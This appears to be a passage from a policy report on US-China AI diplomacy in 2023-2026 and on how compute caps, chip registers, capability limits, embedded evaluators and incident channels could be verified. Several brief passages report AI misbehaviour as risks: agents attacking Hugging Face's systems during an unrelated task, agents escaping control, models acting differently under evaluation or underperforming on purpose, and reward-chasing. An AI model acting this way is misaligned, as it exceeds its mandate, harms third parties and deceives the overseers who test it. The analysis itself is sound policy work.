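China and the United States first held high-level talks on AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to start the work. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

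Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily that both governments publicly called the meeting "constructive". The attendees' account in the Los Angeles Times is more informative, but it may be one-sided because the only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department.

The delegations probably wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the talks as a way to manage security risks. Chinese officials saw them more as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate. Washington had imposed its first broad chip controls 19 months before, so a delegation trying to steady relations would naturally bring them up, and could still believe the risks were real.

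In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing. China's press release suggested there would be a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round never took place under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

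In Peru in November 2024, the two governments did reach one agreement, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that they could agree on something about AI. But the limit was easy to accept because it applied equally to both countries and didn't require either to give up chips or cancel training runs.

Even this limit leaves room for argument about what it covers. An article from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and argues that both sides should also consider the possible benefits of using AI there. It favours red lines that both countries could accept. Such a line might, for example, keep AI out of launch decisions but let it help analyse radar data.

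### Global rules and the United Nations

Beijing has been more forthcoming about global rules. In July 2025, it hosted a high-level meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai and issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which supports a central role for the United Nations. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, repeated this position in September 2026 and said it would make global governance fairer, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

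China has also offered other countries technology. In September 2026, Xi proposed both an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and a global framework based on consensus, according to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. Asia Times reports that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, two months earlier.

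These proposals would spread Chinese AI and give more governments a say in the rules, but they would not require Chinese developers to train smaller models. A UN system would take years to negotiate, so supporting one commits Beijing to little in the meantime. China can also expect support at the UN, since most members have no frontier developers of their own and benefit from cheap open-weight models. The proposals may be sincere, but they are little evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit that held back its own developers.

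Xi also raised AI with President Trump at their meeting in South Korea in October 2025, listing it with telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the areas where the two countries could work together. According to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025), it was unclear how the White House had responded.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

American interest in talks revived after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed reopening an emergency channel, the Los Angeles Times reports. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments agreed to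 talk even though Beijing banned some Nvidia chips during the same visit.

Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times. Some Americans valued the talks as a source of information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, spoke of learning about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and even of exploiting the vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

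Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The leaders agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue. The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages, which match almost word for word. Both versions say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

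The two texts differ only slightly, apart from Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the State Council "in" November. The American fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out. China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page statement with few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

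China's account of the leaders' conversation covers more than incidents. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). "Misuse" could include a terrorist using a model to design a weapon, but also an American company or agency using AI against China.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Washington may be willing to accept only an arrangement limited to the two countries.

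Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow AI development. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) also reports Xi's more cautious statement that AI must always stay under human control. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its technology to China.

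### Shenzhen, November 2026

In early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He had earlier suggested that they might also discuss AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

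Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship and to cooperate more on AI.

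CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the White House had published no account of its own by 20 November. The White House did publish *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), which promotes a Fox News interview from Shenzhen. The American version of what the leaders agreed therefore comes from what Trump and Bessent said afterwards.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the commitment. One covers "any military decisions", while the other bars AI from acting alone only in "major" operations, which would allow an autonomous drone to attack a single vehicle. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)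 reports that neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks or has explained how it would work.

The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when officials would negotiate them. A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported on a speech in which Trump opposed worldwide rules. In the speech, which Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes at length, he objected to any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle the technology. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails apply only to China and the United States.

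| Summit and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which Xi also accepted | "AI" |
| September: dialogue | Risks and benefits, next round by November | Risks and benefits, next round in November |
| September: incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| November: control of AI | "Joint guardrails" (Trump, spoken) | Coordination to keep AI under human control (written) |
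| November: military decisions | Humans must be involved (Bessent, spoken) | Not mentioned |
| November: action plan for relations | No written account by 20 November | Agreed |

The September items that appear in both governments' texts are the firmest evidence of what Beijing has accepted, because each government published them knowing the other would read them. The military commitment is much less certain. China might have left it out because the leaders discussed it only briefly, or because China did not want to bind its army in public. Bessent might also have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific.

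China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, although the Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry had both objected to the new rule that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as its best chance of doing so. If so, Chinese officials may have kept the dispute out of the leaders' meeting to win more from it later, so the omission does not show that chips are a low priority for Beijing.

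### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

China came closest to giving an answer on limits in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI developers to slow down. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to stop smuggling and remote access. Two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also criticised it, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

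Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, set out the reasoning in the state newspaper Global Times. He said Amodei admits that a slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. This is a fair objection to the essay as a basis for negotiation, because a country has little reason to join a slowdown proposed by someone who also wants it to fall further behind. Amodei would presumably answer that democracies need a lead before they can safely slow down, but that argument is aimed at Washington and is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

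Other replies questioned the motives behind the essay. In an editorial, Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily compared the American companies that supported the essay to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list. But it wanted the two governments to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the planned dialogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

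The essay combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, so the reaction to it doesn't show what Beijing would think of a slowdown alone. The critics focused on the chip controls and on China's exclusion.

Some Chinese specialists have made more practical suggestions. Liu Chong of CICIR, a state-affiliated international relations institute, rejects a single fixed red line and proposes graded responses and a shared vocabulary for risks. Liu also wants the United States to disclose information first. China's position in the race alone can't explain Liu's objection to a fixed line, because an equal ceiling on capability would constrain American developers before Chinese ones. The demand for American disclosure is easier to understand, because American laboratories have the most advanced models and know the most about how they fail. Chu's remarks also show why Chinese officials might not want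 to go first.

A Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on shared dangers. Her examples include technical exchanges on safety tests and exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI accident. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunction in another's AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao Junyong, in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), thinks the opportunity for cooperation is shrinking as AI moves into weapons and nuclear decisions.

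None of these proposals includes a cap on training compute, a register of chips or a pause in development. The passages on AI in China's accounts of the three 2026 summits don't mention such measures either. No detailed official or scholarly Chinese response to them appears to be widely known, although one could exist in specialist journals or records of private meetings. Washington has not officially proposed such limits, so Beijing has had no need to answer, and its silence is not a refusal.

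China's own draft export rules include a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Beijing probably does not object to measuring compute in itself. Letting foreigners check the measurements would be a much larger step.

### What the talks can bear

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". He thinks they also found extreme risks a little abstract because they were less interested in AGI than Americans were. The second explanation has weakened since Geneva, because Xi has warned of a loss of control and Framework 3.0 describes real incidents. Chinese officials have probably grown more suspicious of a trap, because Washington has kept tightening its chip controls while asking for safety talks.

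Remler doubts that China was ever as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. He says it fell behind because it lacked compute, and that Chinese technologists admired Mythos "to the point of despair". The Los Angeles Times warns that in earlier negotiations on trade and cybersecurity, Beijing won easier terms by claiming to be behind, and American officials later regretted some of the results. China may try this again, but tests of Chinese models and counts of Chinese chips both support the claim that it is behind in AI.

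American officials are bargaining too. Trump says the US leads in AI by a year or more, which is longer than most tests suggest, and a negotiator with a large lead has less reason to make concessions. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China about governing AI. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, which gives Beijing another reason to doubt that Trump can keep his promises.

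Chris McGuire, who supports denying chips to China, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, he argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives China little reason to accept a freeze and the United States little reason to share what it knows. McGuire still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

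James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He said arms control is not a suitable model for AI at this stage because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he would rather discuss standards and guidelines. At the same event, Matt Sheehan suggested that engineers could compare ways to contain dangerous models or to test models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. These exchanges would not require either country to accept a binding restriction first.

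Even the incident channel needs more work than the announcement suggests. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report to the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. An escaped AI agent that shut down a hospital would clearly qualify, but one that briefly entered a foreign website might not, and reporting it would also reveal something about the security of the reporting government's companies.

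If Beijing uses the channel to report an incident involving a Chinese model before foreigners discover it, that will be stronger evidence of cooperation than any summit statement, because the disclosure could embarrass a Chinese company and help its competitors.

### Would Beijing accept a limit that may leave it behind?

The diplomatic record gives little support for Assumption 6. The nuclear agreement did not affect the race to build better models, and the dialogue and incident channel require no restraint in training. If China confirms it, Bessent's military agreement would restrict how armies use AI, but not how capable the models become.

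The record does not refute the assumption either. Beijing kept talking after Washington cut off access to rented chips, and it has not publicly demanded a guaranteed supply of chips as a condition of a safety agreement. But the talks have so far concerned risks and incidents, which are much easier to discuss than limits on China's developers.

The 2025 draft treaty would require far more of China than anything Beijing has accepted, including foreign inspectors in Chinese factories. Chinese officials who already suspect that American proposals are traps would find plenty in the text to confirm their suspicion. An American offer to slow AI development in both countries without also tightening the chip controls would be a better test of assumption 6, but Washington has not made one.

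## What the evidence implies for each kind of negotiated limit

The 2025 draft treaty combines many restrictions, but governments could negotiate them separately. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, count or cap chips, limit what models can do, put evaluators inside laboratories, or tell each other about accidents. Each option relies on some of the six assumptions more than others.

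| Design | Assumptions that matter most | How they stand | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Frontier AI needs many chips (1), which outsiders can find (2) | Good for a high cap, poor for a low one | Both countries if low, some American developers if high |
| Register or cap on chips | Outsiders can find the chips (2), and allies control supply (3) | Good for new Nvidia chips, poor for smuggled and Chinese ones | China under a freeze, the US under an equal ceiling |
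| Limit on capability | Beijing can make developers comply (5) and would accept the limit (6) | Fair for large developers, untested for acceptance | The US, at first |
| Evaluators in laboratories | Beijing can open its laboratories (5) and would agree to (6) | It can, but has not offered to | The laboratories with the most valuable secrets |
| Incident notification | Beijing can make developers report (5) | Partly | The country with more incidents |

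### A cap on training compute

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, it performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The time needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

That is 1,000 chips for a month, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000. Training on 8-bit numbers, as some developers do, could halve the number of chips needed.

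| Cap (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in a month | Approximate power | Models above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Every DeepSeek flagship since V3, and the leading American models |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Probably Kimi K3, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Grok 4, but no known Chinese model |

Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100e. That many chips could form 1,300 clusters that could each break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP every month, but only 13 that could break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP as quickly. Each of those 13 would need about a sixteenth of all the smuggled chips if the high estimate is right, or a third if the low estimate is right.

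Small clusters are also harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors looking for small clusters would therefore have many more buildings to check. Hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

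A government could also cheat by spreading the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose some, so the work would take longer.

A low cap is harder to check than a high one, even at sites inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the owner records what every chip does and inspectors rerun some of the jobs. The owner must then show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a banned training run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year. Inspectors would have to account for about 92 percent of that time to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 99.9 percent to rule out one of 10²⁴.

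Slowing the links between groups of chips would make inspectors' job easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but they could not efficiently train a model together. A single group of 128 H100s would take about seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 62 years to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

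No government has much experience with any of this. Ansari finds that compute rules in Europe and the United States have relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The case for a high cap resembles the reasoning behind the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

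A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be fairly easy to verify, but it might not restrict much. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, so it appears to bind only the United States, and American developers may not often need to exceed it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家). He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

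A cap of 10²⁵ would affect both countries. China's flagship models are already near or just over it, and the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect could exceed it in about a month. A cap of 10²⁶ could also start to constrain Chinese developers soon. Moonshot's training runs grew about sevenfold in size in a year, and another sevenfold increase would take the company past 10²⁶ in 2027 if it could get the chips.

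If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁵ after about two years and to 10²⁴ after about four to keep the same capability out of reach. An agreement whose initial cap was easy to verify would therefore need much more intrusive inspections within a few years.

### A register or cap on chips

Inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because every chip passes through one of a few factories. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also report their own locations, but anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make that chip appear to be elsewhere.

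New chips would be the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored site, however low the threshold, because there are so few suppliers. They count only three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), none of them Chinese. But Huawei already makes chips with Chinese memory, so a register would also need inspectors at SMIC and CXMT. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

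Chips already in use are harder to register, in China and elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. American negotiators would therefore have gaps to explain too.

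A register without a cap would let both countries keep their chips, but it would probably disadvantage China more than the United States. A truthful Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips and help American investigators trace the smugglers. Beijing would have little reason to make one unless Washington promised not to use it for enforcement. The two governments could start with sites above 10,000 H100e, most of which satellites can find anyway, so that each could check the other's first declaration against its own intelligence.

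A cap on the number of chips is harder to make fair. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so an equal cap at China's level would require it to switch off about 86 percent of its chips, which no American government is likely to accept. A freeze at present levels would stop China from adding the chips Huawei makes, and Beijing would probably see it as the kind of trap it already suspects.

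### A limit on what models can do

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. They do not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

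Their preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other tests. It shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The score that OpenAI reports is the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions produce a lower score. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently at around 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model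 scoring 0.99 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model scoring 0.76 as if it were choosing among 2.1.

Pachocki argues that perplexity stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks, which developers have to replace once models get nearly everything right, and that it has tracked progress from GPT-3.5 onwards. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute because more efficient methods account for much of the recent acceleration.

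Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on a broad capability index, where higher is better.

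| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and requiring a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

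Kaplan's objection matters even more for an agreement with China. Huawei's chips are better suited to post-training than to pre-training, and a limit on the loss alone would leave Chinese developers free to do post-training. The two countries would also need a common test. thezvi notes that scores change with the data and the way a model divides text into tokens. Inspectors using a test based on an American company's code might learn little about a model trained largely on Chinese text.

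Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems, but their results depend on which tests the governments choose. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from about one to six months, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the developer had given them its real model and that it was not performing badly on purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government.

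An equal limit on capability would constrain American developers first, because they are ahead. Chinese developers could keep advancing until they reached the same level, probably within four to eight months. That makes an equal limit easier for Beijing to accept than the other binding limits, though Liu Chong opposes a single fixed line. Washington may be harder to persuade, because the limit would eliminate the lead that American policy is meant to protect.

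### Evaluators inside laboratories

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) proposed that the United States legally require embedded evaluators, together with limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

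Amodei's plan for China has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this with the American-Soviet agreements that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the laboratory could tell the difference, at least in principle.

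Early experience shows how hard this would be between rivals. METR, an American research group, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that might help other developers, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. An American company that withholds such evidence from the public would be very unlikely to show it to an evaluator from China.

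A more realistic arrangement would have each country use its own evaluators and exchange their conclusions, but each government would have to trust evaluators chosen by the other. China's safety framework gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access, so Beijing would first have to create one. It would also have to cover dozens of developers, while the United States could start with three or four.

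American laboratories probably have more to lose from foreign evaluators, because they publish less about their methods and have stronger unreleased models. Chinese laboratories would worry about revealing their chip supply, because an evaluator with an employee's access would quickly learn which chips a company used and perhaps where it got them. An agreement might therefore have to bar evaluators from reporting on chips, in which case the evaluators could not help enforce a compute cap.

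### Notifying each other of incidents

Incident notification requires the least from China, and the two governments have already agreed on a channel for it. Beijing only has to make its developers report serious failures and then decide which of them to pass on. Nobody has to count chips or stop a training run.

Neither side can prove that the other has reported everything, but victims provide a partial check. In 2026, while working on an unrelated task, agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If something similar happened across a border, the victim might notice the attack before the developer's government reported it. Each government could then compare the reports it receives with what its own companies have found. Failures that stay inside a laboratory have no outside victim, so they would be much easier to conceal.

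At first, the United States would probably have more to report, because its companies have the most capable models and run them in large teams of agents. Its laws and press also make incidents harder to conceal. American officials would therefore give away more information than Chinese officials would, though a warning from China about a dangerous model could make the exchange worthwhile.

Notification does not slow AI development, but the definitions of dangerous behaviour that officials agree on for the notification channel could later be reused in a limit on capability.

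### What open weights do to a limit

Open-weight models complicate all five designs because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so a limit has to take effect before release. If governments later decide that a published model was too capable, they can only restrict future models.

The main problem for a compute cap is further training of existing models. Anyone who downloads a strong model can improve it with far less compute than training one from scratch would take. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training. But 100 H100s could reach that cap in a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten say a cluster of that size fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Verifying the cap would be nearly impossible without control over almost every chip.

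Open release also makes evaluation and incident reporting less effective. Evaluators can monitor a model inside the developer's laboratory, but not the copies that other people run or modify. If a modified copy of a Chinese model attacked a hospital from a server in Brazil, Beijing and the developer might not know enough to report it. The incident channel would need rules for models that are developed in one country and cause harm from servers in another.

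Foreign governments can test a published model without asking permission, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. They can count its parameters and look for traces of the chips that trained it. A rule that pushed Chinese developers to keep their models closed would remove one of the best sources of information about them.

Restricting open release would hurt China more, since its companies have too few chips to serve many foreign users themselves and rely on open release to win them. Hindustan Times raises the question of whether open-weight developers would accept a shared limit at all. They might accept a narrower rule, since Moonshot has already removed hacking material from a model before publishing it. Beijing could also require a safety test for its proposed licences to export the largest models' weights. The United States has no such licence, so it would need a new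 rule to match.

### Chip controls as a bargaining chip

One view is that Washington should keep its controls because they will eventually lead Beijing to accept an agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that a longer American lead buys time to manage the risks and strengthens the United States in negotiations. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but are held back by a lack of compute. If so, chips are what they most need from the United States.

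Amodei also wants to keep the controls, but mainly as insurance. Part 2 of his essay calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risks. By the earlier rough calculation of the capability lag, controls that cut China's compute to a tenth would add about eleven months to the American lead, a good part of the time he wants.

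The counterargument is that controls give Washington leverage only if it would lift them in return for Chinese concessions, since China otherwise has no reason to make any. Beijing has also turned down H20s and H200s, so it may not value American chips as much as Chinese developers do. Any leverage will shrink as Chinese memory production grows.

The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps show where this disagreement lies. The model uses four quantities to represent a race between a leader and a laggard: the gap between them, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both countries would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so better verification could help. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According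 to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan assumes the second outcome and tries to prevent it by denying China chips. In the model, however, that outcome ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The model simplifies both countries, and a laggard with too few chips may be unable to sprint even if it wants to. Still, if the model is right, Xi's warnings about loss of control matter more for an agreement than the number of chips in China.

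Another option is to ease the controls in exchange for verified limits. Washington could supply the computing power that Chinese developers badly want in stages, as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its promises. The H200 rule already provides for licences, chip tests and lists of remote users. Rented compute would suit such a trade better than exported chips, because Washington could cut it off if Beijing expelled the inspectors. Beijing also seems to value rented compute more, since it turned H200s away but protested at losing rentals.

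Opponents can reply that even rented chips produce models that China would keep if the agreement collapsed. The trade might also suit neither government. In 2025, Beijing asked for relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory. That memory would help China build its own chips, and Washington could not take it back later. Washington could easily cut off rented compute, so relying on it would leave China dependent on the United States, which Beijing has tried hard to avoid. Chinese officials could also doubt that the next president or Congress would honour the deal.

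A more pessimistic view is that the controls make serious talks fail. Chinese complaints at the Geneva talks and in the reaction to Amodei's slowdown plan focused mainly on them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of governing AI through compute, and describes a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first will win. President Trump has publicly said much the same. A Chinese official who hears that has good reason to suspect that any limit the US proposes is a way to win the race.

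The two governments have reached agreements since the first controls, but only ones that required them to give up little. Nobody knows whether the controls are compatible with a binding limit on training, because neither government has proposed one.

The evidence best supports a limited trade in which Washington allows China temporary access to rented compute, and China in return declares its large data centres. Satellites could partly check those declarations, and both sides would put less at risk. Washington cannot win a Chinese concession with controls it will never relax, and lifting them all at once would give up its only means of enforcing an agreement short of threats. It will probably get the best terms before about 2028, while China is still short of memory for its own chips.
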